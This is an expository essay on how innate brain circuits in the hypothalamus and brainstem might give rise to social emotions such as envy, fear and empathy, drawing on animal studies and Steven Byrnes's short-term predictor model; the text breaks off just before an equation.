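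Cloth could partly replace a companion. After isolated mice had run through a cloth-lined tunnel 30 times, they sought less contact with other mice, whereas a bare tunnel made no difference. While they touched the cloth, more than 90% of the isolation neurons became less active and about 35% of the reunion neurons became more active. Those percentages come from only 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons. Another strain, which minded isolation less, showed no preference for cloth. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of isolation depend on sex and context, so results from female mice may not apply to males (*Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*).

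Evolution probably favored this circuit because mice are safer in groups. For a wild mouse, gentle touch nearly always comes from other mice, so touch is a good enough sign that they are nearby. The circuit can therefore work without a concept of a group, or even of another mouse.

### Emotion without a cortex

Experiments on animals suggest that some emotional reactions survive the loss of the cortex, as expected if circuits like these produce them. In the 1920s, the physiologist Philip Bard removed the cortex and other parts of the forebrain from cats. A light touch could make the cats hiss, growl, arch their backs and lash out with their claws, as long as the rear part of the hypothalamus was still in place. Physiologists called this "sham rage." The cats aimed their attacks badly and usually calmed down as soon as the touching stopped.

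Social behavior can also survive the loss of the cortex. In 1994, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his colleagues reported that rats whose cortex had been removed soon after birth still wrestled playfully with other young rats, although they pinned each other less often. The cortex seems to direct and restrain these behaviors more than it produces them.

Some children are born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills the space where most of the cortex should be. The usual cause is a stroke or infection before birth. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with several of these children and their families, and described them in 2007 in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*. The children smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried, fussed and arched their backs when upset. They also seemed to prefer familiar people.

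This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because affected children often keep some cortex and people who know a child well may read too much into a smile. Merker described delight and distress in these children but nothing like Ben's complaint about the cookies. That fits the idea that the complaint needs learned concepts, but these children can't speak, so a similar complaint would be hard to detect.

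### How much of this applies to people

The evidence from people is strongest for hunger. A few children inherit mutations that prevent them from making leptin. They are constantly and intensely hungry, and leptin injections reduce their appetite. We would expect this if the human hypothalamus has a hunger circuit similar to the mouse's.

For social behavior, the argument relies mostly on anatomy. *Tourette Syndrome as a Disorder of the Social Decision Making Network* describes a set of connected regions, including parts of the hypothalamus, that help control mating, parenting and aggression and that researchers have found in all vertebrates. Humans have probably kept at least some of these regions' functions. But the same region could do different things in a mouse and a person, particularly since people rely much less on smell.

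In 2002, French doctors reported that a man with Parkinson's disease suddenly became aggressive when they stimulated an area in or near the back of his hypothalamus during surgery. Neuroscientists have the same kind of evidence from mice, but this report describes only one patient. In 2020, Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and their colleagues scanned 40 adults after ten hours without food and after ten hours without company. A part of the midbrain that releases dopamine responded to pictures of food after the fast and to pictures of people socializing after the isolation. This suggests that people can crave company somewhat as they crave food, though the study didn't identify what in the brain keeps track of the need.

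Brain scanners aren't good at measuring activity in the human hypothalamus. It has a volume of about four cubic centimeters, and a typical functional scan divides the brain into cubes two or three millimeters across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. If human hunger and fullness neurons lie as close together as those in mice, a scanner will average their activity, and an increase in one group could hide a decrease in the other. Nearby arteries and air-filled sinuses also disturb the signal. A scan that finds no response in the hypothalamus is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

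### Are anger and fear inborn?

Even if people have circuits like these, they may not have a separate one for each emotion, such as anger or fear. Psychologists have disagreed about this for more than half a century.

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a small number of basic emotions evolved, including anger, fear, disgust and happiness, each with its own facial expression. His best-known evidence comes from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders when he visited in the 1960s. He and his colleagues told them short stories, such as one about a person whose child had died, and asked them to choose the matching face from a set of photographs. The Fore chose the face Ekman expected much more often than they would have by chance, although they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

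Panksepp reached a similar view by studying animals. He proposed seven emotional systems below the cortex, including ones for rage, fear, care and play. His strongest evidence was that electrical stimulation of particular places produces organized emotional behavior in many mammal species. Animals also work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off, so the stimulation seems to feel good or bad to them as well as making them move.

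Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and neuroscientist, thinks emotions such as anger are categories that people learn. In her view, the brain interprets sensations from the body using concepts learned from a person's culture, so a racing heart may become anger in one situation and excitement in another. She doesn't think everything about emotion is learned. Doyle and Lindquist (2017) explain that on views like hers, people in all cultures have feelings that are more or less pleasant and more or less intense.

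Barrett's best evidence is how much emotions vary. In the 2019 review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and four other scientists concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but usually express anger in other ways and also scowl when they aren't angry. In 2018, a group that included Barrett combined about 200 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar responses, and didn't find a distinctive pattern for each emotion. When her group asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles however they liked, the piles didn't match Ekman's categories.

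Byrnes argues in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* that both sets of experiments are sound but test different claims. Ekman's stories show that facial expressions aren't arbitrary customs, but not that the Fore already had a concept like the English "anger," because the stories describe the concept to them. The Himba experiment shows that people don't all divide up faces the same way, but they could still share innate expressions without sorting photographs by them.

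Byrnes himself thinks people have innate behaviors, controlled by the hypothalamus and brainstem, and learned emotion concepts, stored in the cortex. The innate behaviors include laughing, vomiting and the Duchenne smile, which crinkles the skin around the eyes. Blind babies smile without anyone teaching them. Byrnes compares emotion concepts to words for parts of the body. Everyone has a bump at the base of the thumb, and one Amazonian language has an ordinary word for it, but most English speakers have never heard of the "thenar eminence." Similarly, people could share an innate reaction that their language doesn't name, or use one word for several reactions.

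Barrett might accept some of this, since Byrnes notes that she counts vomiting, freezing, running and fainting as innate human behaviors. She could also accept the results on mice if the attacks weren't called "anger." Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "emotion." In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes attributes to her the view that an animal without emotion concepts has no emotions, while he is willing to use "emotional state" for whatever combination of hormones and active cell groups an animal has at the moment, even if the animal has no concept of it.

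If a person has learned that people cry at funerals, that expectation can help bring on tears. Byrnes accepts that learned predictions feed back into innate circuits, but still thinks scientists can study the circuits separately. That view is easier to defend for a mouse whose neurons respond to a touch of cloth than for an adult brooding over an insult.

Like Byrnes, Ellis and Solms (2017) combine innate emotions with a learning cortex. In *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, they argue that innate emotional systems guide the brain's development and that the cortex has no innate cognitive modules. Their claim about the cortex is stronger than the evidence supports, but they show that someone can agree with much of what Panksepp said about emotion without accepting innate concepts.

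### What "innate envy" could mean

The experiments on mice suggest a loose interpretation of "innate envy." A human circuit might react to something that often accompanies another person's advantage, such as a sign that they are pleased, rather than detect the advantage itself. It might then produce an unpleasant feeling that English speakers call envy in some situations and disappointment or resentment in others. People whose language has no word for envy could have the same circuit.

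Indignation is harder to build in because it requires a moral judgment. According to Byrnes, Ekman regarded righteous indignation and cold, seething rage as different kinds of anger. The innate part of indignation could be an aggressive impulse that also occurs when a stranger shoves someone or a drawer won't open. Learning would then have to supply the idea of a wrong, and probably much of what determines the target of the anger, since a mouse will attack a glove when its attack neurons are active.

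Claims about innate social emotions are easier to test if they specify what triggers a reaction and what the reaction does. Byrnes's recipe for envy specifies both. A hypothalamic circuit could easily produce its negative reward. It is much less obvious how the circuit could detect that somebody else is happy, because another person's happiness isn't a hormone, a smell or a touch.

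## How an innate reaction becomes attached to a learned concept

Fear of spiders is easier to explain than envy, because an innate circuit can detect something small skittering across the floor. But people also feel nervous when they imagine a spider or hear that one is behind them, and a detector for skittering things doesn't respond to the word "spider." Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to connect the concept with the reaction, using the reaction itself as the training signal.

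### Learning to flinch

Byrnes illustrates the mechanism in *Intro to brain like AGI safety 4 the short term predictor* with a golf example. If someone repeatedly shouts "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits you in the face, you will start to flinch at the shout. Byrnes calls the circuit that learns this a short-term predictor, because it predicts an event a fraction of a second ahead. Its inputs can be almost any signals from elsewhere in the brain, relevant or not. When the ball hits, the circuit receives a supervisory signal. In the simplest version, it then strengthens its connections from whichever inputs tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the blow. The circuit's output makes you flinch.

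Genes could instead build in a flinch at anything that grows quickly in the field of view. That would work from birth, whereas a predictor has to learn from a few blows first. But a predictor can learn to flinch at a low ceiling in one particular cave, which evolution can't have prepared anyone for. It can also use learned concepts, such as the knowledge that one is playing golf.

This is how Byrnes avoids the symbol grounding problem. The genome only has to connect a large number of cortical neurons to the predictor. Learning then picks out the useful ones, so the genome doesn't need to specify which neurons will carry the concept of golf. Genes can lay down the pathway for the predictor's output in advance, though they can't do this for the concept.

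For spiders, the process would go like this:

1. A detector in the brainstem responds to something skittering.
2. The detector sets off an innate reaction, including a racing heart and a jittery feeling.
3. The same reaction provides a supervisory signal to a predictor, which strengthens its connections from the cortical neurons that are active at the time. These include the neurons for the concept of a spider.
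4. Later, someone says there's a spider in the bath. The concept becomes active, the predictor responds, and the heart races with no spider in view.

Byrnes explains a liking for chocolate in the same way. Genes can connect the tongue's sweetness receptors to reward, but "chocolate" is a learned concept. After a child has eaten some, a predictor of sweet tastes starts to respond to the wrapper, the word and the cupboard where the chocolate is kept.

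Byrnes also calls these predictors thought assessors. According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each trained by a different innate signal. One might predict goosebumps and another crying. Fruit flies have something similar on a smaller scale, with about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that each send signals to their own compartment of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. So a brain can train many predictors separately, but this doesn't show that human brains have one for each social emotion.

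### The update rule

A simple formula describes how a predictor learns:

new prediction = old prediction + rate × (signal − old prediction)

The part in parentheses is the prediction error, the difference between the actual signal and the predicted one. The rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that the predictor corrects each time. Suppose the concept of a spider starts with a prediction of 0, a real spider always produces a signal of 1, and the rate is 0.3.

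| Encounter | Old prediction | Error | Change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Each encounter removes 30% of the remaining error, so the person learns most from the first spider and less from each later one. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn this way. *Cerebellar control of fear learning via the cerebellar nuclei* explains their idea that the rate of learning depends on how unexpected the outcome is.

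In Rescorla and Wagner's full model, the error depends on the combined prediction from everything present. Suppose the person's fifth spider is in a web, and they have never noticed a web before. The spider already predicts 0.76 of the reaction, so the error is only 0.24, and the web gains 0.3 × 0.24, or about 0.07. If the person had seen the web with the very first spider, it would have gained 0.30. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found this effect in rats. Once they had learned that a noise predicted a shock, they learned little about a light that he added later. The effect helps a predictor rely on informative concepts instead of everything that happened to be present.

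Under this rule, fear should also fade if the signal stops. With a signal of 0, a prediction of 0.76 drops to 0.53 and then to 0.37. But in Byrnes's version, the predictor's output can set off the reaction, and the reaction is the supervisory signal. A false alarm of 0.76 would then produce a reaction of 0.76, so the error would be zero and the prediction would not fade.

Byrnes therefore suggests that the brainstem normally follows the predictor but overrides it when the brainstem has better information. His example is a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school and wanted to join a stage crew. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, and then the fear suddenly disappeared. Byrnes thinks a brainstem circuit eventually forced Burns's body to calm down because nothing was happening. The signal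 would then have been far below the prediction, giving the predictor an error to learn from. Byrnes admits that this is speculative.

The rule is too simple in at least one respect. In experiments, a fear that has faded often comes back after a break, even though the animal has had no more shocks. This would not happen if fading had reset the prediction to zero. The brain seems to keep the old association and learn something new that suppresses it.

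### Keeping daydreams out

A predictor that strengthens its connections from whatever is active will sometimes learn the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines that he is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when his brainstem detects a spider in the corner of his eye. The active concepts in his cortex are about her, so the rule above would raise thoughts of her from 0 to 0.30 as predictors of a spider, while the concept of a spider might gain nothing.

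In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes two safeguards, one of which is involuntary attention. The detector turns the eyes and head toward the spider and also makes the cortex attend to what the eyes are seeing. He thinks some visual areas are largely disconnected from the eyes while someone is imagining a dress, which is why a person can picture the dress while looking at a swamp. Involuntary attention reconnects them, so the daydream stops and the cortex represents the spider.

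The other safeguard is a variable learning rate. Byrnes suggests that a predictor like this one learns only while the person is attending to what they see. While they are imagining or remembering, it still produces its output, but its learning rate is zero. Otherwise, people might lose a useful fear of spiders by thinking about them when none are present.

There is good evidence that a reaction can be innately easier to connect to some kinds of input than to others. In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavored water while a light flashed and a noise sounded. Rats that then received shocks avoided water that came with the light and noise, while rats that became ill avoided the flavor. Learning rates also seem to vary. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes work that uses the Rescorla–Wagner model alongside one by John Pearce and Geoffrey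 Hall, in which animals learn faster about cues whose consequences have recently surprised them.

These findings support the idea of controlled learning, but not the claim that the learning rate is zero during imagination. In 2018, Marianne Reddan, Tor Wager and Daniela Schiller taught people to expect a shock after a tone. Afterward, imagining the tone reduced their reactions about as effectively as hearing it without the shock. Therapists also treat some fears by having patients imagine what frightens them. At least some predictors must therefore keep learning during imagination. Byrnes suspects that the chemical messenger acetylcholine is involved in controlling attention and learning rates, but says he doesn't know the details.

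### Evidence from fear

Neuroscientists have tested the idea of a teaching signal most thoroughly in studies of fear learning in rats. *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction* explains that signals about a cue, such as a tone, and signals about a shock reach the same zones of the amygdala. When the signals arrive together, the connections that carry the cue signal can come to trigger the reactions that the shock produces.

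Some of these signals seem to come from the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps to produce defensive behavior and belongs to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which electrical stimulation of the upper part of this region replaced a shock. Rats came to fear a tone, or the chamber they were in, without any painful external stimulus. When researchers used a drug to quiet the region, rats had trouble learning to fear a tone that came before a real shock. The region also responded less to the shock as the rats learned to expect it, as a prediction error should. Patients who had this area stimulated during surgery reported intense fear. One said, "Something horrible is coming, somebody is now chasing me."

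Kim and colleagues then studied a more natural threat by having a robot predator lunge at hungry rats as they left a nest to fetch food pellets. Of 94 neurons recorded in the upper periaqueductal gray of five rats, 22 fired more when the robot approached. The researchers also used light to activate this area in nine rats that had never seen the robot, and all nine gave up on the pellet and fled to the nest. The same light had no such effect on four control rats. In the amygdala, neurons that responded to this stimulation were more likely to respond to the robot.

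So an innate defensive region can send signals that drive learning in a region where animals learn what to fear. One finding fits this account less well. *Cerebellar modulation of memory encoding in the periaqueductal grey and fear behaviour* reports that neurons in the lower part of the periaqueductal gray responded when a tone ended, and that the response gradually shrank as the rats learned that no shock would follow. That looks like a prediction error, but in rats trained with a one-second gap between the tone and the shock, the neurons still responded at the end of the tone, not when the shock was due. The gap may have been too short for the rats to notice.

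A tone is much simpler than most human concepts. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues told people that they might get a shock whenever a square of a certain color appeared. Nobody got a shock, but the square still made people sweat slightly more and increased activity in the left amygdala. They reacted to a threat they knew about only from being told, as in the last step of Byrnes's spider example.

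The first step, an innate detector that produces fear, is less certain for spiders and snakes. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories usually aren't afraid of snakes. In 1989, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed such monkeys edited videos of other monkeys reacting with fear. The viewers learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not flowers or a toy rabbit. Monkeys may therefore be born ready to learn quickly about certain shapes, but get the fear itself from another monkey's alarm. Byrnes's account would need only a small change, since the detector could direct attention or raise the learning rate instead of producing the whole reaction.

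### Newborns and faces

Within minutes of birth, human babies turn their heads and eyes to follow three dark blobs, two above and one below, more than the same blobs rearranged. In 1991, the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed a two-process theory to explain how this leads to adult face recognition. An innate mechanism, CONSPEC, makes newborns look at anything with roughly the layout of a face. A separate learning mechanism, CONLEARN, starts with no knowledge of faces and learns about them from what the baby looks at.

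In the spider example, the innate detector labels an experience as frightening, whereas CONSPEC mainly controls which experiences the cortex gets. A baby that keeps looking at faces gives its cortex thousands of examples, from which a general learning procedure could learn to recognize faces.

If the theory is right, the crude preference should fade as learning takes over. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) report this fading in *Face detection mechanisms*. Babies gradually lose interest in the static three-blob pattern over their first months, and by five months they are more attracted to moving faces with finer detail.

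Kobylkov and Vallortigara think that neither a preference for coarse patterns nor a preference for shapes with more elements in the upper half is enough on its own to explain how newborns respond to faces. An upside-down face pattern is as coarse as an upright one, but newborns can tell them apart. Recordings of electrical activity from newborns' scalps also show no general preference for top-heavy patterns. Contrast, symmetry and the outline of the head do affect newborns' responses, though, so the detector may combine several simple tests.

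The detector's location is also unclear. Morton and Johnson thought it was beneath the cortex, and the superior colliculus is an obvious candidate. In monkeys, neurons there respond quickly to face-like patterns, but they respond about as strongly when the patterns are upside down. In babies one to four days old, part of the brain's response to face-like patterns seems to come from the cortex. The cortex could have an innate face detector, or it could be receiving signals from a detector elsewhere. The macaques that grew up without seeing faces don't settle the question, because normal face patches could depend on experience even if an innate detector first directed the monkeys' gaze.

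A computer model shows that a learner can build richer concepts from crude cues. *Asterisk* describes work from 2012 by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, whose model started with a detector for one thing setting another in motion. Hands often set things in motion in front of a baby, so the model could use these events to learn what hands look like. It could then learn to judge where people were looking, assuming that people tend to look at what their hands are doing. The model shows that babies could learn this way, without an innate concept of a hand or a gaze, but not that they do.

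### Imprinting

Some birds become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and follow it around. In nature the object is nearly always their mother, but in experiments goslings and chicks have become attached to people, boots and boxes. Genes don't need to specify what the mother looks like, because a chick can learn this at an age when she is almost certain to be the most noticeable moving thing nearby.

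The learning rate in the update rule is high for a period after hatching and very low afterward. A crude detector picks out a suitable object and sends a supervisory signal to a predictor, which learns the object's appearance. Once the rate has dropped, the predictor keeps what it has learned, and its output can reward the bird for staying close to the object.

Chicks also have some innate preferences. In the 1980s, Johnson, Gabriel Horn and their colleagues found that chicks raised in the dark preferred a stuffed hen to a red box after running in a wheel, although they had seen neither object before. They were just as attracted to a jumbled hen if its head and neck were intact, and about as attracted to a stuffed polecat, an animal that eats chickens.

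Horn and his colleagues partly separated this preference from learning. Damage to one region of the chick's forebrain greatly weakened an attachment to a red box, but had much less effect on chicks trained with a stuffed hen. The innate preference apparently survived the damage. Morton and Johnson drew on these results in developing their theory of human infants.

Hormones at least partly control when a chick can imprint. In 2012, a group led by Koichi Homma found that imprinting causes a thyroid hormone to enter the chick's brain. Giving the hormone to chicks whose sensitive period had ended allowed them to imprint. This is good evidence that a simple chemical signal can control when a particular kind of learning happens, as Byrnes's account requires. But chicks kept in the dark stay ready to imprint for longer, which suggests that learning about one object helps to end the sensitive period.

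Kobylkov and Vallortigara recorded neurons in chicks that had never seen a face and found some that responded strongly to the three-blob pattern, but much less when it was upside down or asymmetrical. These neurons were in an area that combines information from several senses, not in a simple visual reflex pathway. The signals may come from deeper in the brain, possibly the amygdala. If they don't, a fairly specific visual category can be innate even in a higher part of a bird's brain.

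### Growing up together

In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood tend to feel sexual aversion to each other as adults. Evolution could favor this because the children of siblings have a higher risk of genetic disease. As with imprinting, the brain could rely on a time window instead of a concept of "sibling", because for most of human history children who shared an early home were usually siblings.

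The best tests come from places where unrelated children grew up together. On Israeli kibbutzim, children lived in communal houses with others of about the same age. In 1971, the sociologist Joseph Shepher reported that none of 2,769 marriages among people raised this way was between two people who had been together without a break for their first six years. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied Taiwanese families that adopted a young girl and later married her to their son. These couples had fewer children than other couples and divorced more often, particularly if the girl had arrived before the age of about three. Other factors, such as bad treatment of the adopted girls, may have made these marriages unhappy, but they don't easily explain why the age of arrival mattered.

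Later research supports a weaker version of the claim. In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up on kibbutzim, and many remembered being attracted to others in their group. People can avoid marrying their childhood companions for social reasons, so marriage records may exaggerate the aversion. But when Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed adults from kibbutzim in 2012, those who had lived with their peers longer found the thought of sex with them more unpleasant.

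In 2007, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found that people who had seen their mother caring for a newborn sibling reported strong aversion however long they had lived with that sibling. Younger siblings can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, and their aversion depended on how many years they had lived together. This suggests that people estimate kinship from several cues, not just time together, and that a single critical period is too simple an explanation. The Westermarck effect has held up fairly well as a tendency, but nobody has identified the circuit behind it.

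### Other routes to the same trait

People everywhere can share a trait without having learned it from an innate signal. In 2019, Byrnes made a list of possible routes, which also includes these:

- **Direct wiring.** Some reactions need no learning, such as the liking for sweet tastes.
- **Similar learners in a similar world.** Young children think a dog that has been altered to look like a cat is still a dog, but that a toy boat cut into the shape of a car has become a car. Byrnes suggests that children reach the same conclusion because they learn in the same way from similar plants, animals and objects.
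- **Shared culture.** People learn about fire from one another.

The routes can combine. People might learn the concept of a fair share from one another, while an innate signal makes them care about it.

### Can genes find a concept?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about an abstract matter such as death, or about cheating on a partner. Like Byrnes, he reasons that the genome can't encode in advance where the brain will store a learned concept. If he is right, evolution had to shape people's values indirectly, through simpler signals.

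Turner uses the example of people born blind to answer the suggestion that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everyone. People born blind still care about others, but they develop very different functional areas, so a circuit connected to the usual place for the concept of a person would probably miss it.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected to this argument later that year in a critique of Turner and Quintin Pope's theory of human values. He pointed out that the genome reliably builds a heart without scanning the body to find out where the heart is. He thinks evolution could produce a fear of death in the same way, even if nobody understands how. He also cited a large body of research on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million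 pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Political values are about 40% heritable, and Miller lists sensitivity to injustice among heritable moral traits.

However, Turner's argument is about how genes affect values, which heritability doesn't reveal. Suppose two people encounter spiders the same number of times, but genetic differences give one a signal of 1 and the other a signal of 0.5. With a rate of 0.3, their predictions after four encounters are 0.76 and 0.38. If they met the spiders in a basement, they may also differ in how they feel about basements. A twin study could then find that fear of basements is heritable even though no gene encodes anything about basements, just as voting is heritable even though nobody thinks the genome describes ballots.

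Miller also argued that if genes only set up simple rewards early in life, heritability should decline as experience accumulates. The heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. But innate signals keep operating throughout life, and some change with age, as sex drive does at puberty. Byrnes adds that people need time to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. For example, a child whose temperament favors authoritarian politics can't adopt those politics before hearing of them.

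Miller is right that an argument about addresses doesn't rule out direct wiring. Turner himself put the chance that the genome can access several of the mental events he was interested in at less than 4%, but by 2024 he had raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a technique that makes an artificial neural network store certain knowledge in a chosen part of the network. Brains might do something similar. The visual regions for faces and text form in consistent places, so genes could connect a predictor to roughly the right area, and the predictor could then learn which neurons matter. It could also start with a few useful connections, although Byrnes doubts that human predictors do.

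Indirect shaping would be hard to test if it could explain any result. But some findings would count against it:

- People react appropriately to an abstract situation the first time they understand it, although nothing earlier in their lives could have trained the reaction.
- Researchers find cortical neurons that represent something like unequal shares before any relevant experience, with genetically specified connections to the hypothalamus.
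- The reaction develops normally in people or animals that never receive the signal that supposedly trains it.

The last test counts against the simple explanation that a detector for faces or voices supplies the training signals for social emotions such as gratitude or guilt. As far as Byrnes knew in 2019, people who are both deaf and blind have the usual social emotions. If that is correct, innate circuits must be able to get the information in some other way.

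## How a circuit that cannot understand people could respond to their feelings

A simple circuit can detect a spider by its shape and movement, but it often can't detect another person's good fortune this way. Suppose you read in an email that a colleague got the promotion you wanted. Nothing on the screen looks, sounds or smells like a pleased person, but you know that she is pleased and you aren't. If an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces your reaction, it must have some other source of information about her feelings.

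Some feelings do come with simple signs. Laughs, sobs and screams sound much the same everywhere, and newborns often start crying when they hear another newborn cry. A laughter detector could train a short-term predictor just as the spider detector does. The predictor would learn which situations make other people laugh, and eventually the email alone might be enough to activate it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that rats might similarly just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. For humans, this kind of mechanism is the simplest alternative to his own explanation.

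The rival explanation has difficulty accounting for the social emotions of people who have never heard a laugh or seen a smile. In the early 1970s, the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt described children born deaf and blind who smiled, laughed and cried, and who frowned and stamped when angry. This shows that they had feelings, but not that they reacted to other people's. Helen Keller, before she had learned any language, tipped over the cradle in which her baby sister was sleeping, and later attributed this to jealousy over their mother's attention. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, so faces and voices could have trained her brain before then. Touch may also play a part, as it does for the mice that accepted cloth as company. Deaf-blind people's social emotions are therefore evidence against a system that depends entirely on faces and voices, but not against every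 system that relies on simple signs.

### From one's own feelings to other people's

In 2019, Byrnes suggested that people use a model of their own emotions to understand everyone else's. A baby's cortex learns to predict the baby's emotions, using the emotions as the training signal. The same model also works for other people, who get upset about much the same things. Innate circuits already receive the model's output, so they also receive a signal when the cortex predicts that someone else is angry. The brain then has to learn the difference between "I am angry" and "she is angry." Byrnes didn't know how it did this, and he warned that the whole idea was speculative.

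By 2022 he had named the signal, which he now calls a transient empathetic simulation. In his example, you have a predictor that has learned to make you cringe when someone is about to punch you in the stomach. When you watch a stranger get punched there, the pattern of activity in your cortex is different but overlaps with the pattern for your own stomach, so the predictor sends a weak cringe signal. Genes set this signal's route to the brainstem, so a circuit there can respond to it without representing strangers or stomachs.

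This "simulation" is brief and automatic. Byrnes compares it to seeing a chair, which activates the concept of a chair whether you want it to or not. In the same way, seeing someone get punched activates a concept related to pain for a fraction of a second. Ordinary empathy lasts longer and often takes effort, and your own feelings come to match the other person's. Byrnes thinks this happens when the signal is strong and lasts long enough for the brainstem to produce a matching response.

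Part of his evidence is introspective. When a friend is impressed by something he did, he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines the friend being impressed. This is weak evidence, particularly since he warns elsewhere that people are bad at noticing such brief shifts of attention.

### Why the signal should fade

The 2022 version had a serious problem because the brain should learn to ignore the signal. Byrnes explains why in *Against empathy-by-default*, a reply to the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2023 that empathy arises without any special mechanism. In Millidge's account, a brain that learns to value its own happiness will represent other people's happiness in a similar way, so it should come to value theirs somewhat too.

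Byrnes answers with the example of tofu and feta. They look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta, but only until the first bite. Adults can like one and hate the other. If learning can distinguish these two foods, it can surely distinguish eating tofu yourself from watching your friend Ahmed eat it, since only eating it yourself leaves you full.

Under its update rule, a predictor could quickly stop responding to the sight of someone else being hurt. Suppose its prediction when you see someone else punched starts at 0.4, and its learning rate is 0.3. No blow lands on you, so the signal is 0 each time. The prediction falls to 0.28, then 0.20, then 0.14. After ten such sights it is about 0.01, and most children have seen far more than ten other children get hurt.

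The argument is strong, but spillover might last longer than his example suggests. Faded fears can return, and a mistaken cringe could reinforce itself, just as a false alarm about a spider could.

In the comments on the essay, one reader offered a different defense of Millidge's conclusion. Children depend on other people, so another person's happiness often predicts something good for them, and being nice continues to benefit them later in life. Byrnes replied that people drop habits when their circumstances change. He had learned as a child that he must not drive, but started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. Teenagers often seem indifferent to their parents' happiness even while they still depend on them. The commenter's theory can explain why people are pleasant to those who might return the favor, but it less easily explains why someone would be sad to hear that a former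 teacher in another country is ill.

Byrnes accepts that some of the overlap remains, because the concept of happiness is part of both "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy," no matter how differently a person values the two. An innate circuit could use that overlap, but only if something stopped the predictor from learning to ignore it.

### Ignoring one's own body

Byrnes's 2024 solution begins with an innate signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species, so in people the flag means roughly "thinking of another person." Crude innate detectors for other people switch the flag on. They also train a short-term predictor, which can later switch the flag on when the other person is absent.

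His example is a conversation with a woman called Zoe:

1. Zoe walks in. The detectors respond, your attention jumps to her, and the "thinking of another person" signal comes on.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal cuts your attention to sensations from your own body, such as your heartbeat, temperature and pain.
3. The parts of your cortex that represent those sensations are now free to settle on whatever fits the rest of your current thought, which is about Zoe. If she seems stressed, they represent stress.
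4. A predictor translates this pattern into a signal that innate circuits can use. Because the "thinking of another person" signal is on, they treat the stress as hers.

In the third step, the cortex disconnects from the body, much as it disconnects from the eyes when someone imagines a dress while looking at a swamp.

Byrnes proposes that the signal doesn't fade because the brain has at least two predictors of the same bodily reaction, in this case arousal, which includes a racing heart and alertness. One predictor uses what you see and learns while you attend to it. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, it learns that her arrival is stressful for you. The other uses the cortex's representation of bodily feelings and learns only while you attend to your own body. It learns only that feeling stressed goes with being stressed. This is useful because the genome can't specify in advance which cortical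 neurons will represent stress, and this predictor finds them.

The second predictor isn't learning while you think about Zoe, so it isn't corrected when her stress fails to predict yours. The innate circuits can therefore receive signals both that Zoe makes you nervous and that she is nervous herself. Byrnes guesses that the first predictor is in the amygdala and the second is near the front of the brain, in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex.

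This system could give an innate circuit information only about other people's feelings. You can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but your brainstem can't use that information because nothing in it represents saxophones. It does have signals for arousal, body temperature and goosebumps. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can respond directly to how someone seems to feel, but not to what the person sees or believes.

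People's own bodily states influence what they think others are feeling to some extent, and a strong influence would count against the proposal. In 2003, the psychologists Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than those who hadn't to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. People evidently don't fully separate their own bodily states from other people's feelings, at least when they have time to think. Byrnes could reply that his mechanism lasts only a fraction of a second, but such a brief mechanism is also harder to test.

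### A circuit for compassion and spite

How you feel about someone's pleasure depends on who they are to you. Byrnes therefore proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that combines the other person's apparent pleasure with two other signals. One indicates whether the person is a friend or an enemy. The other is your arousal when you notice and recognize the person, which reflects how much is at stake for you. For example, you may feel equally warm toward your neighbor and your boss, but your boss's moods probably affect you more.

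Byrnes describes the circuit with diagrams. This equation is a paraphrase:

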